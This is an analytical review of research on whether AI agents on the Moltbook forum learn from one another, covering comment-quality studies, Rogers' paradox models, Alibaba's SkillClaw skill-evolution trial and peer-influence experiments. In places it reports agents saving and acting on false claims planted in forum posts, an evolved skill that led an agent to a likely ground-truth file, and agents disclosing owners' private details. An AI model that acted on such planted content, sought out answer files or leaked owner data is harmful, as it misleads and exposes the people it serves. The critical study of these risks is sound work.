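Those comments lacked a topic because the topic software covered only English. The language detector classed 2,419,999 of the 2,828,465 comments as English, which leaves exactly 408,466. It could not identify the language of about a third of these, mostly very short texts or strings of emoji, but the rest were in Chinese, Spanish, French and other languages. A careful reply in Chinese to the post on context compression would count as low-substantive. The comparison with posts is uneven as well, because the 4.7% leaves out the 71,947 posts that were not in English.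 If the team had treated posts in the same way as comments, the figure would have been 24.6%. The share among English comments alone is probably the fairest:

1,354,845 ÷ 2,419,999 ≈ 56%.

Even this is a rough estimate, because up to a fifth of the comments in a formulaic topic may have no near-duplicate, while a topic just under the threshold counts as substantive despite being full of copies. To check some of the other labels, three authors reviewed 200 posts by hand and two of them reviewed 200 comments, without seeing the software's answers. They judged themes, topics and emotions, and for posts also whether the subject was AI, people or something else. The authors acknowledge that none of these checks covered the low-substantive label.

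The checks they did make were not very reassuring. Agreement between the two reviewers on comments was weak, with kappas of 0.07 for theme, 0.16 for topic and 0.27 for emotion. The first two are low partly because the reviewers found nearly every label acceptable, which leaves little variation for kappa to measure. More seriously, the software's label for the subject of a post matched the reviewers' majority label only 35% of the time (kappa 0.09). The finding that agents write disproportionately about themselves depends on that label.

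The estimate of empty comments has better support from outside. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, combined three other datasets with a total of 3.5 million comments and asked whether each comment in a sample of about 50,000 belonged to its post. They removed common words such as "the" and compared what was left, where c is a comment, p its post and r a post chosen at random:

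J(c, p) = words in both texts ÷ words in either text

Spec(c, p) = J(c, p) − the average of J(c, r) over ten random posts.

A positive score means that a comment shares more vocabulary with its own post than with other posts, and 65% of comments did not have one. Some of these were relevant but used different words. In the sample, 56% of comments had no words in common with their post, but a second measure, based on meaning, found that 29% of those were related to it. Counting them as related lowers the share of unrelated comments to about half, close to the corrected figure for formulaic comments.

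Both studies can misclassify the comments most relevant to whether agents learn. "Setting this up tonight" would score zero or less if neither "setting" nor "tonight" appeared in the post, and it would count as formulaic if enough agents wrote the same thing under other posts. Shekkizhar and Earle found that longer comments were more specific to the post, and that only 27% of replies to another comment shared no words with it. The agents seem able to engage with what a peer has written, but most of their comments are short and don't engage this way.

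In long threads, fewer than 10% of the words were new to the discussion by the thirtieth comment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the stock of words already used grows in any conversation, and the study includes no human threads for comparison. A language model classified 13% of a sample of 2,000 comments as substantive and 28% as spam. The researchers chose three-quarters of that sample from comments with no distinctive link to their post, so these percentages do not describe Moltbook as a whole.

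### Threads that their authors leave

If agents were improving one another's skills, an agent that posted a tip would probably come back to read the advice in the comments and respond to it. *Form Without Function*, by Saber Zerhoudi and colleagues at the University of Passau, looked for this in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from a 40-day period. In 91.4% of the threads with comments, the original poster never commented. In 85.6%, no comment received a reply. The typical thread had two commenters.

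The second figure includes threads with only one comment, which are flat by definition. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that far fewer of the long discussions were completely flat. Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some nested replies, because Moltbook did not supply deep threads in full. But Dube and colleagues, who collected complete threads, found that 94.7% of comments responded directly to the post, so the general pattern of flat discussion holds.

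When authors don't return to their posts, it is harder to argue that discussion improves skills. The physician's agent, for example, could use the advice on splitting up text for its podcasts only if it saw it. Readers, however, can copy a procedure whether or not its author returns. An author might also read replies without answering them, and until about 1 March Moltbook's checklist for visits did not include checking for replies.

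Zerhoudi and colleagues next used a classifier trained on human debates to classify how comments relate to what they answer. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases, support in 34.2%, rephrasing in 1.3% and conflict in 0.01%. Most of the pairs seem to come from the start of threads, since the paper lists about 319,000 first comments and 320,000 replies to first comments. The earliest comments are also the most likely to come from fast automated accounts.

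Someone following instructions shouldn't be expected to argue for or against them. "Which audio program did you use?" neither supports nor contradicts a podcast tutorial, but an agent trying to build the skill might ask it. Supportive comments may be empty praise. The near-absence of conflict is more revealing, because even if the classifier misses polite objections, a rate of one in ten thousand suggests that agents very seldom tell one another that a procedure is wrong.

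The forum's communities do little to help an agent find the right lesson. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. They sorted posts into 13 subjects and found that 92.5% of the 863 communities with at least ten posts covered nearly all the subjects in similar proportions. The travel community had no posts about travel. An agent that needed a skill for booking trains would do better to search the whole site than to rely on community names.

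Their evidence on links can be read in more than one way. Of 971,325 links, 48.4% led to ClawHub, while Wikipedia and the largest archive of research papers together received under 0.2%. The team treats ClawHub as part of Moltbook's own infrastructure and concludes that the platform links only to itself. But ClawHub is where agents get skills, so a community that shared skills could also produce these 469,664 links. However, four-fifths of all links were in comments rather than posts, which is more typical of advertising than of tutorials. Deciding between the two explanations would require data on which skills the links led to and whether any agent then installed them.

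### What a silent reader could learn

All these measures assume that learning would show up as conversation. Holtz questions this in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). Moltbook may be a "thin simulacrum" of human online behaviour, or agents may have a social life that looks different from human conversation. An agent that reads a tutorial and builds the skill without commenting, as most people do when they follow a recipe online, would fit the second explanation but be missing from every count of comments, replies and returning authors.

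Silence is even weaker evidence because the most talkative accounts are unusual. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the 100 most active agents that were still present near the end of the study period. One performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. No assistant could read a post and compose an answer in that time, so the account was almost certainly running a script. Less active agents showed somewhat more reasoning in their comments. Totals for the whole site therefore reflect the activity of scripts more than that of assistants working for an owner. Still, Dube and colleagues report that low-substantive comments came from across the population, not just from the busiest accounts.

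If this defence is right and comments are a poor guide to what agents learn, then the praise and promises that Chen and colleagues coded are a poor guide too, and neither side can settle the question by reading more threads.

The argument from memory also has a gap, because an agent doesn't need to remember a tip if it acts on it at once. Suppose the agent that replied to "The Nightly Build" really did create a scheduled job during the same visit. The job would run every night from then on, even if the agent kept no note of the post. A peer's information would have changed the agent's behaviour for good, which is functional learning by the sceptics' own definition. OpenClaw's memory design makes lasting change less likely but doesn't rule it out.

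Dube and colleagues write that their data cannot show whether the remaining 37.7% of comments, over a million, contain durable learning or just higher-quality default-mode completions. Their claim that OpenClaw lacks the preconditions for learning from social content is too strong given this uncertainty. It is more accurate about automatic storage than about everything an agent might do with a post.

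The paper also suggests that the forum may act as a memory for the group. Posts remain after each agent forgets, and other agents read, reuse and rewrite them. An agent whose owner asks for a podcast months later can still use the podcast tutorial, much as a person can look up a recipe instead of memorizing it. The paper cautiously describes this as an appearance of learning at the level of the platform, and it does not trace any particular idea from one agent to the next.

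An external memory is useful only if agents consult it at the right moment. Moltbook has a search function, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignore the site's features unless their checklist includes them. An agent that looks only at the latest posts will rarely find an old tutorial when it needs one. The forum could plausibly serve as an external memory for agents that search before they start a task, but there is little evidence yet that many do.

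Agents forget by default, but owners can change what their agents retain. Dube and colleagues propose an experiment that gives agents lasting storage for what they read and tests whether their behaviour then changes. If it does not, they reason, the limit must lie in the language model. Zhang and colleagues came close to running that experiment when they varied how firmly the owner asked the agent to save what it had learned.

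| Owner's request | Saved after reading one post | Saved when one post in 20 held the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 8.9% |
| Polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0% | 17.8% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 13.3% |
| Request to review the session and update `MEMORY.md` | 91.1% | 28.9% |

The saved claims also affected later work. After the strongest request, and without web search, agents acted on the claim in a new session in 75.6% of runs with a single post and 17.8% of runs with the longer feed. The claims were false and every comment on them expressed agreement, so a useful procedure under ordinary conditions might be used more or less often. Still, a forum post can clearly enter an agent's memory file and affect a later decision without any change to the model.

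OpenClaw has since begun to withhold memory files that it classes as untrusted, so the strongest request might achieve less today. It still promotes information from the owner, so an owner who likes a tip can pass it on in conversation. But then a person has chosen the lesson, and the owner has learned at least as much from the forum as the agent has.

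## The view that sharing helps only when lessons are tested first

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the claims that agents saved and acted on were all false. The agents had learned from their peers in the functional sense, but their owners were probably worse off for it. A third view of skill-sharing responds to this problem by holding that pooled experience can improve agents, provided that someone or something tests each lesson before others rely on it. The theoretical case for this view comes from anthropology, and the practical case rests largely on SkillClaw, a system that a team at the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026.

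### Why copying alone may gain nothing

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled a population in a changing world, where one behaviour works best at any given time. Each member either looks for that behaviour by trial and error, which takes effort and sometimes fails, or copies another member, which takes little effort but may pass on something out of date. Rogers found that copying made the population no better or worse off in the long run, even though it saves effort. This result is now known as Rogers' paradox.

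Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) rebuilt the model in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. In their version, the best behaviour changes with probability u = 0.01 at each step, trial and error finds it with probability z = 0.66, and trying costs c = 0.05. Copying is free and exact, but the copier gets the behaviour of the step before. Their simulation takes the cost off the chance of success and includes births and deaths. The paradox is easier to follow if the right behaviour is worth 1, the cost comes off that payoff, and whichever way of learning pays better spreads:

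payoff from trial and error = (1 − c)z = 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627

payoff from copying = (1 − u)q = 0.99q,

where q is the share of the population that already has the right behaviour. While nobody copies, q is 0.66, so the first copier earns 0.99 × 0.66 ≈ 0.653 and does better than everyone else. Copying therefore spreads. But copiers discover nothing, and the more of them there are, the longer the population takes to notice that the world has changed. If a share x still uses trial and error, the long-run average of q satisfies

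q = xz + (1 − x)(1 − u)q,

which gives

q = xz / (u + x(1 − u)).

The average score from copying, 0.99q, falls as x falls. Copying stops spreading when that score drops to 0.627, the average score from trial and error. At that point q is about 0.633, x is about 0.19, and about four-fifths of the population copies. Everyone then averages 0.627, the same as before anyone copied.

In the full simulation, with 1,000 agents over 200,000 steps, about 58% of the population had the right behaviour in the long run, with or without copying. Collins and colleagues then added an AI system that anyone could freely consult and that updated itself at each step to match the population's average. The figure stayed at 58%, even when they made the AI easier to learn from than other people, or more reliable. A skill registry resembles this AI in that it also gives easy access to what others have already worked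 out.

### What a check changes

Copying selectively does not solve the problem. Collins and colleagues tried withholding the AI whenever trial and error was expected to do better. People relied on it much less, but the population's average did not change. The algebra suggests this is because both ways of learning do equally well in the long run, so picking the better one in advance gains nothing. As the paper notes, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had already found in 1995 that some strategies help the individuals who use them without helping the group.

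Checking the copied behaviour itself does help. Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed this strategy in 2007 under the name critical social learning. A critical learner copies first, and turns to trial and error only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. The chance of ending up with the right behaviour is then

1 − (1 − 0.99q)(1 − 0.66).

If everyone learns this way, that chance must equal q in the long run, so q = 0.66 / 0.6634 ≈ 0.995. Almost everyone has the right behaviour, and few need trial and error. Collins and colleagues found the same improvement in their simulation, though it was smaller when the world changed quickly. In the simple formula, q falls to about 0.80 when the world changes every other step.

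The formula assumes that a learner always recognises a bad copy, but the result also holds under a weaker assumption. A check that catches half of the bad copies and never rejects a good one gives a q of 0.98. A check that rejects half of all copies at random gives 0.65, slightly below the q of a population that never copies. The benefit therefore depends on whether the check can tell good lessons from bad, though it can be fairly weak.

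Copying causes trouble in Rogers's model because it replaces discovery. Conditions favour sharing more among assistant agents, which still have to discover procedures because their owners keep giving them jobs that nobody has written a skill for. The physician's agent, for example, could not have copied an email-to-podcast procedure if none existed. The model fits better when a procedure goes out of date, such as when a website changes its login page and every agent that installed the old skill keeps using it. The model gives good reason to doubt that sharing helps automatically, but it does not predict what will happen on Moltbook.

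Another of the simulations is relevant to systems that write lessons as well as pass them on. Collins and colleagues let the AI learn by its own trial and error. When this took little effort and usually succeeded, the whole population did better. When it took little effort but often led the AI to wrong conclusions, it made the whole population do worse unless people checked what the AI told them.

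### How SkillClaw selects lessons

Filtering experience before reuse is an old idea in agent research. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a quality-control stage and give the example of Voyager, an agent that kept only its own successful runs as material for new skills. SkillClaw (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) filters the combined history of many users' OpenClaw agents.

During the day, the system records every session in full, including the owner's request, each action, each tool result and the final answer. Ma and colleagues want the whole record because most faults in a skill are procedural. An agent may put an argument in the wrong format or take two steps in the wrong order, and the final answer seldom shows which mistake occurred. A language model condenses each session into a summary of eight to fifteen sentences.

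The system then groups the sessions by the skills that the agents used. For a skill s, the group is

G(s) = {τᵢ : s ∈ Kᵢ},

where τᵢ is a session and Kᵢ is the set of skills used in it. Sessions without any skill form their own group, which may reveal procedures that nobody has written down yet. Ma and colleagues call the comparison within a group a "natural ablation", after experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. That is too strong. Within a group the skill stays the same while the users and tasks vary, so the comparison can show where a skill fails, but not whether the agents would have done better without it.

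A second language model, the evolver, reads the successes and failures in a group together, then refines the skill, creates a new one or skips the group. Its instructions are to keep whatever the successful sessions relied on, prefer small edits, leave out general advice that an agent already knows, and skip the group when the evidence is weak. If the agent ignored correct information already in a skill, the evolver should attribute the failure to the agent and leave the skill unchanged.

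At night, users' idle machines run the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, with the same tools. A model compares the results for success and stability. If the new version does better, every user's agent has it the next morning. If it does worse, the system keeps it on file without distributing it.

A skill for handling failed uploads went through this loop several times. Developers use a program called Git to track versions of their code, and uploading changes with it requires a login. On the first night the evolver proposed `git-push-with-auth-fallback`, which tells an agent without a working login to save its changes to a file instead of getting stuck on the upload. It passed, and all the agents had it on the second day. The second night's version made the filenames consistent, and the third night's added other ways to log in and a search for exposed passwords. Both passed.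 On the fifth night the evolver proposed treating a frozen upload as a failed login, and on the sixth it added settings for the developer's identity. Neither version beat the one already in use, so the agents kept the third night's version.

### The six-day trial

Ma and colleagues tested SkillClaw with eight simulated users over six days. Alibaba's model Qwen3-Max ran the agents, wrote the skills and judged the nightly tests. The tasks came from *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a set of 60 long assistant tasks in six categories. Ma and colleagues report results for four categories, leaving out Productivity Flow and Code Intelligence, which together contain 22 of the 60 tasks. The table's last column counts only the rises that followed a night when the system accepted new skill text.

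| Category | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain | Gain after new skill text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Interaction | 6 | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Search & Retrieval | 11 | 22.73% | 34.55% | 11.82 | 7.27 |
| Creative Synthesis | 11 | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | 10.23 |
| Safety & Alignment | 10 | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 | 0 |

The average gain over the 38 tasks is 9.5 points, but 3.4 of those points appeared after nights on which the skills had not changed. The system had retested the same skills, got a higher score and recorded it as an improvement. According to the paper's nightly log, the second rise in Search & Retrieval came from a retest, although the paper attributes it to a sequence of better skills.

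The entire Safety & Alignment gain, from 24.00% to 32.00%, appeared only after a retest. The git skill had passed its test three nights in a row while the category's score stayed at 24.00%. That score may have been an old result that nobody had updated, in which case the git skill may deserve some credit for the gain. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

All the gains that followed new skill text came after the first night's text. The evolver kept proposing text on the remaining five nights, but none of it raised a category's score. Over the whole trial, the system tested new text for a category 19 times and rejected it 13 times. This is fair evidence for having a filter, since most of what the evolver wrote did not measurably help. It is weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that skills keep improving as experience accumulates.

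A separate test used three custom requests and a single round of evolution. The average score rose from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, for extracting basic information from 21.7% to 69.6%, and for working out deadlines only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Ma and colleagues explain that the agent had failed to save reports because it lacked local details, such as the right folder or format, and that a skill supplying those details fixed the problem. They chose the requests to isolate failures of this kind, so the average gain of 42 points shows that the mechanism works on suitable problems but is little evidence of how common such problems are.

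### How much of the gain is luck

Keeping the best of several noisy scores makes progress look larger than it is. Social Interaction stands at exactly 60.34% on each of the last five days, which fresh runs of a language model would hardly produce, so the table appears to carry the best result forward:

reported score on day t = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ),

where sₜ is the score measured on day t. A series like this can never fall. If the skills had no effect at all and the scores varied at random with a standard deviation of σ, the highest of six would on average lie about 1.27σ above the true level.

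Ding and colleagues ran four other models three times each and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 4.9 points in the categories that SkillClaw reports. Even the largest would inflate a score by only about 6 points. But their paper also lists task-by-task results from a single run of each model, and some of these are much further from the three-run averages. In Social Interaction, for example, the listed tasks average 83.4% for GPT-5.4 and 47.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against three-run averages of 69.0% and 70.3%. Across the four models, the largest gap is 23 points in Social Interaction, 19 in Search & Retrieval, 6 in Creative Synthesis and 3 in Safety & Alignment.

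The repeated runs did not include Qwen3-Max, so its scores may vary more or less than those of the other models. If they vary about as much, luck could easily account for the gains in Social Interaction and Search & Retrieval. The gain in Creative Synthesis is the most likely to be real, because it followed new skill text and, at 10 points, is well above the usual variation.

The skill behind that gain, `validate-tmp-workspace-inputs`, tells the agent to check that the files and folders in `/tmp_workspace` are in order before it starts. The benchmark keeps its tasks in that folder. The agents had probably learned something useful, but mostly about how the test was laid out. An assistant might learn its owner's folders in the same way, but that lesson would be of little use to a peer whose owner arranges files differently.

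The lesson may also help a stronger model less. Qwen3-Max began at 22.73% in Search & Retrieval, where GPT-5.4 averages 60.0% without added skills. Under the search skill that the system accepted on the first night, an agent should confirm that a file exists before opening it, which a better model may do anyway. Models have also improved since the trial, and the best overall score on the benchmark's project page, also titled *WildClawBench*, has risen from 62.2% to 67.2%.

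### Tests on familiar tasks

The evolver learned from the same tasks that the trial used for scoring. According to its instructions, each session file names the benchmark task and can include the average score and the number of successes. In the Social Interaction category, the paper describes six starting skills that correspond to the six tasks, and three of the candidates have names such as `03_task6`.

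That candidate is the only one that the system accepted in the category. It covers a job in which the agent gathers updates from several departments' chat messages, reconciles the figures and drafts a brief for the board. The evolver turned a loose description into a strict order of steps, with firmer rules for filtering messages by project, giving priority to finance data, and confirming the contact details of the chief operating officer. If only this task improved, it would have had to gain

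6 × 6.33 ≈ 38 points

to produce the entire rise in the category. That is a plausible jump for one task whose instructions the system had just rewritten with the task's results in view, and it would tell us nothing about the other five.

Testing on familiar tasks has some value, because real assistants do many of the same jobs every day. An owner who wants a newsletter turned into a podcast each morning doesn't need the skill to work for anything else. But SkillClaw is meant to let one user's experience help other users, whose jobs will be similar but not identical. A convincing test would keep some tasks hidden from the evolver until the end, and this trial did not.

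One of the paper's case studies suggests a more serious problem. The agent had to write a script for SAM3, a model that finds objects in images, and run it on four examples. Following an evolved skill's instruction to search nearby folders when an expected file was missing, the agent found a file named `gt_boxes.json`. In computer vision, "gt" usually means ground truth, the correct answers used to mark a program, and "boxes" are the rectangles that show where the objects are.

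Ma and colleagues list the file among the useful things the agent found but do not say what it contained. It was probably an input. According to both Ding and colleagues' paper and the project page, the answers enter the test environment only after the agent has finished. SAM3 can also take a box as part of its input, and three of the four examples in a closely related task appear to do so. The file cannot have affected the reported gains, because the task belongs to Code Intelligence, one of the omitted categories. The skill is still a useful warning, because a system that selects lessons by score will keep a habit of searching nearby folders whether the agent finds a missing image or the answers there.

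### Sharing compared with learning alone

Ma and colleagues write that a single user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a quirk. There is a good statistical argument for this. If a fault turns up in 2% of sessions and each user has ten sessions, the chances of seeing it at least once are

one user: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

eight users together: 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80%.

Pooling therefore matters most for rare faults, and only when users do similar work. If eight people's agents have no tools in common, their eight small samples can't usefully be combined.

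The trial does not test the argument, because it compares the first day with the sixth and has no group of users who learn alone. Most of the gains could have come from rewriting skills after failures, which an isolated agent can also do. For example, a single agent that failed a few creative tasks could have discovered that its workspace was missing a folder, and the fault was common enough for the system to fix it on the first night.

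To separate the effects, an experiment would need four groups with the same model, the same number of sessions and the same budget for writing and testing skills:

| | Lessons tested before use | Lessons used untested |
|---|---|---|
| Experience pooled | SkillClaw as designed | Every proposal goes to every user |
| Each user alone | Each agent tests its own revisions | Each agent keeps all its revisions |

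Comparing the rows would show what sharing adds, and comparing the columns would show what testing adds. If sharing helps only when lessons are tested first, it should help in the left-hand column and make little or no difference in the right-hand one. SkillClaw's trial fills in only the top left cell. Ma and colleagues say that testing makes performance much more stable than sending updates out directly, but they report no run without testing.

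Equal budgets are important because the tests take a lot of time and many tool calls. Testing a candidate means running real tasks from start to finish with a full set of tools, both with the candidate and with the version it would replace. On WildClawBench, a single task takes roughly eight minutes and more than 20 tool calls. An isolated agent with the same budget could use it for extra attempts at its owner's tasks, and might improve just as much.

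### One tester or many

In Rogers's terms, a critical learner tries out a copied behaviour and judges the result for itself. In SkillClaw, a central service judges the skills instead, and the next day each user's agent works with the ones the service chose. Moltbook has no such service, and its votes record agents' opinions of a post, so each agent or its owner has to decide whether a procedure is worth adopting.

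Central testing takes less work overall, because the service tests each skill once for everyone. The service also has evidence that no single agent could collect. An agent that reads about an email-to-podcast skill on Moltbook sees the skill author's account of what worked. SkillClaw would have the sessions where the skill failed for other people, which are usually more helpful for improving it. A central service can also keep skills current. Collins and colleagues found that a shared source that updated too rarely left the population worse off, especially when the world changed quickly, while very frequent updates added little. Updating skills nightly would suit most office software.

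The same arrangement spreads mistakes faster. The nightly test's scores are so noisy that some harmful edits will pass, and each one reaches every user by the next morning, whereas a bad tip on Moltbook affects only the agents that adopt it. Ma and colleagues argue that the shared skills cannot get worse over time, since only improvements go in, but this assumes that the test measures quality perfectly. Because the same central test is used for everyone, a revision that works better on most people's machines can also pass while breaking the procedure for an owner with an unusual setup, who had no say in the change.

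Owners would have to give up some privacy too. The physician's agent could describe its podcast skill on Moltbook without publishing the newsletter or the physician's other email. SkillClaw learns from complete sessions, which it uploads to a store that the evolver can read. These sessions contain the request, the results of every tool call and often the documents themselves. Ma and colleagues present it as an advantage that this happens in the background and requires nothing from the user. It may well be one for a company whose employees already share data and tools. Owners who have never met, and whose assistants read their email, have more reason to prefer a forum where an agent chooses what to share.

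## Whether reading peers changes what an agent later does

A lesson can help or harm an agent only if the agent acts on it. Chen and colleagues describe agents that pick up ideas on the forum and try them in their own work, while Dube and colleagues argue that a post loses its influence once it leaves the context window. Both could be right, because a post might affect what an agent writes in the session in which it reads the post, and also how it does a job in a new session days later. Only the later effect is functional learning, and there is much less evidence for it than for the short-lived effect, which is well supported.

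### A search for lasting change on Moltbook

Li, Li and Zhou looked for lasting effects in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's launch to 8 February (*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, 2026). They define socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained contact with other agents, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway.

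To compare posts, they used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated.

They began with drift. For every agent with at least ten posts, they put the posts in order of time, cut the list in half and averaged the vectors in each half. The agent's drift is

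D = 1 − cos(early average, late average).

Drift was generally modest, and the agents that posted most drifted least. The agents did not drift in a common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average post as towards it. Li and colleagues call this inertia.

The finding that busy agents are steadier is at least partly a matter of arithmetic, because an average of few posts is noisy. Suppose an agent never changes, and two of its posts chosen at random have an average similarity of ρ. With m posts in each half, its measured drift will still be roughly

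D ≈ 1 − ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

If ρ is 0.3, an agent with 10 posts will show a drift of about 0.32 and an agent with 100 posts about 0.04, even if neither has changed. Li and colleagues mention small samples as a reason why less active agents vary more, but still conclude that heavy users settle early into a consistent persona. Shuffling the order of each agent's posts and measuring the drift again would have shown how much of it was noise.

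Their test of feedback does include a comparison of this kind. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones. With d for the distance between averages, they calculated

NP = [d(next, lowest) − d(current, lowest)] − [d(next, highest) − d(current, highest)].

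Net progress (NP) is positive if the agent moves towards what earned votes and away from what did not. Repeating the calculation with scores randomly reassigned within each group of ten gave almost the same results, and both the real and shuffled values clustered around zero. Using word sequences instead of meaning gave the same result.

The shuffling makes this a careful test, but the votes may have carried little information. In *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset covering Moltbook's first month, half of the roughly 45,000 agents with a positive reputation score had five points or fewer. Agents with 20 posts probably had more points, but the best and worst of ten posts may often have differed by only a vote or two.

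Li and colleagues' last test was whether commenting on a post influenced an agent by making its own later posts more similar to that post. For each comment, they compared the post with the 20 posts the agent had written before commenting and the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar than the earlier ones, a finding the paper calls "interaction without influence". The results were much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

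This is good evidence that agents on Moltbook generally did not come to write like the agents they talked to. But it covers only unusually active agents, because an agent needs about 40 posts to fill both windows and the average author had 7.5. Every comment also counts as a separate event, and ten accounts wrote about 42% of all comments. The busiest posted 166,624 comments in under two weeks, so scripts may have produced much of the data.

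A single useful tip would barely change the average similarity either. Suppose an agent reads the tutorial on the podcast skill, and one of its next 20 posts describes building something similar. If that post has a similarity of 0.6 to the tutorial and the agent's other posts have 0.1, the average rises by (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 20 = 0.025. An effect of that size in a small share of agents would not visibly change the overall distribution.

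Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents have no shared memory of their community. The result fits that view, but the lack of replies to most of the posts is weak evidence of what agents remember.

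### What text similarity can miss

Li and colleagues measured what agents publish, which may have little to do with how they work. An agent could read the podcast tutorial, install the skill and make its owner a podcast every morning while still posting about consciousness. Its posts would show little drift and no response to feedback or to its partners, even though it had learned something it uses every day. An agent that wrote ten posts about podcasts but never made one would look strongly influenced.

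Similarity scores also don't reliably capture what a text means. In a pilot study on misinformation, described in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) used a keyword search that found no agent repeating a claim, although several had closely paraphrased it. A vector-based measure then failed to separate agents that endorsed the claim from agents that rebutted it. By the same measure, an agent that warned its peers against a skill could look much like one that recommended it.

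Feng and colleagues come to the opposite conclusion from Li's team on feedback. They compared each agent's posts with the persona in its profile, before and after the agent's most upvoted post. Among 9,214 agents, 71.0% wrote posts less like their persona afterwards, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as drift caused by social reward.

There are simpler explanations. Agents often introduce themselves in their first posts, so those posts resemble their profiles. Feng and colleagues also found, in an analysis that did not consider votes, that similarity declined from day to day among agents active for at least a week, from 0.509 to 0.476. And 57.2% of the posts in their dataset were commands for minting crypto tokens, more than half of them from 9 February alone. Unless the team removed these posts from the comparison, an agent that had a popular post in the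 first week and then started minting would seem to have abandoned its persona because of the votes. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence on the effect of votes, because their data end on 8 February and their shuffled scores provide a control that this comparison lacks.

### Influence within a session

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) studied whether agents disclose more about their owners when other agents do. They built an imitation of Moltbook with 124 communities and 2,533 agents running on GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it. Each agent had a fictional owner with about 97 private details on subjects such as health, debts and work. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote 29,945 posts and 81,264 replies, and a language model checked each one against the owner's profile.

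Replies disclosed something private 12.8% of the time when the previous reply in the thread had done so, and 1.6% of the time when it had not. The overall rate was 1.8%. The paper calls disclosure contagious and reports an eightfold increase, but it also gives a figure of 5.1 times without explaining the difference.

These percentages do not show that one disclosure caused the next, because some threads invite disclosure from everybody. More than 16% of the texts in the introductions community disclosed something, compared with under 2% in communities about memory and agent tools. Suppose that 8% of replies are in threads where each reply has a 16% chance of disclosing something, that the chance elsewhere is 0.565%, and that agents ignore the reply before their own. The overall rate would be

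0.08 × 0.16 + 0.92 × 0.00565 ≈ 1.8%,

and the rate after a disclosing reply would be

(0.08 × 0.16² + 0.92 × 0.00565²) ÷ 0.018 ≈ 11.5%.

The rate after a clean reply would be 1.6%. Differences between threads could therefore produce nearly the whole gap even if agents did not influence each other. The real mix of threads may be different, but the comparison needs to use replies from similar threads. The same objection applies to Feng and colleagues' finding that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts on Moltbook were hostile, against 3.6% under other posts.

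Priyanshu and colleagues ran a second, better-designed experiment. They froze the simulated site and made four copies, adding posts in which agents chatted about their owners' private lives. The first copy had one such post in the busiest community, the second had one in each of the three busiest, the third had one in each of the five busiest, and the fourth had one in every community. They then placed one agent at a time in the original or one of the copies, running seven models 1,000 times each. Because the versions differ only in the added posts, comparing them would show how exposure affects disclosure. But the paper reports totals for each model, not how disclosure changed from one version to the next.

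In this experiment, an explicit instruction to keep private information private cut disclosures by GPT-5 from 2,296 to 482, but cut those by GPT-5-mini only from 2,889 to 2,194. How much an agent discloses therefore depends heavily on how well its model keeps following an instruction over a long session.

Usman and Williamson's controlled experiment provides clearer evidence, though the effect they found is small. In each trial, 12 agents debated a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content, over six rounds. In one condition the agents saw only the topic, and in another they also saw the five posts their peers had liked most in the previous round. Seeing this feed made the wording of the agents' final posts more alike, by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the smaller models and 0.011 for the larger ones. Both differences were statistically clear, but the feed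 had no consistent effect on the agents' opinions. Because the agents could still see the feed when they wrote their final posts, the experiment shows influence only within a session. Li and colleagues probably could not have detected a shift this small, so the two studies do not conflict.

Text can sway a model even when it isn't attributed to anyone. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, gave six small open models multiple-choice questions, then showed them six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer and asked again. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer.

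| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six lines from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six lines from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Repeating the right answer without attributing it to anyone also worked, correcting 63.1% of wrong answers. Most of the apparent deference to peers in this experiment was a response to the repeated text. The models tested are far smaller than Claude or GPT-5, so the percentages may not carry over, although in the one family that came in several sizes, the larger models were more easily swayed.

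Exposure can change an agent's behaviour without any lasting adoption. While a thread full of personal details is in the context window, the agent is more likely to add another. Once the thread is gone, an agent with the same model and files has the same tendencies as before. Priyanshu and colleagues write that agents "need not internalise community norms to be influenced by them".

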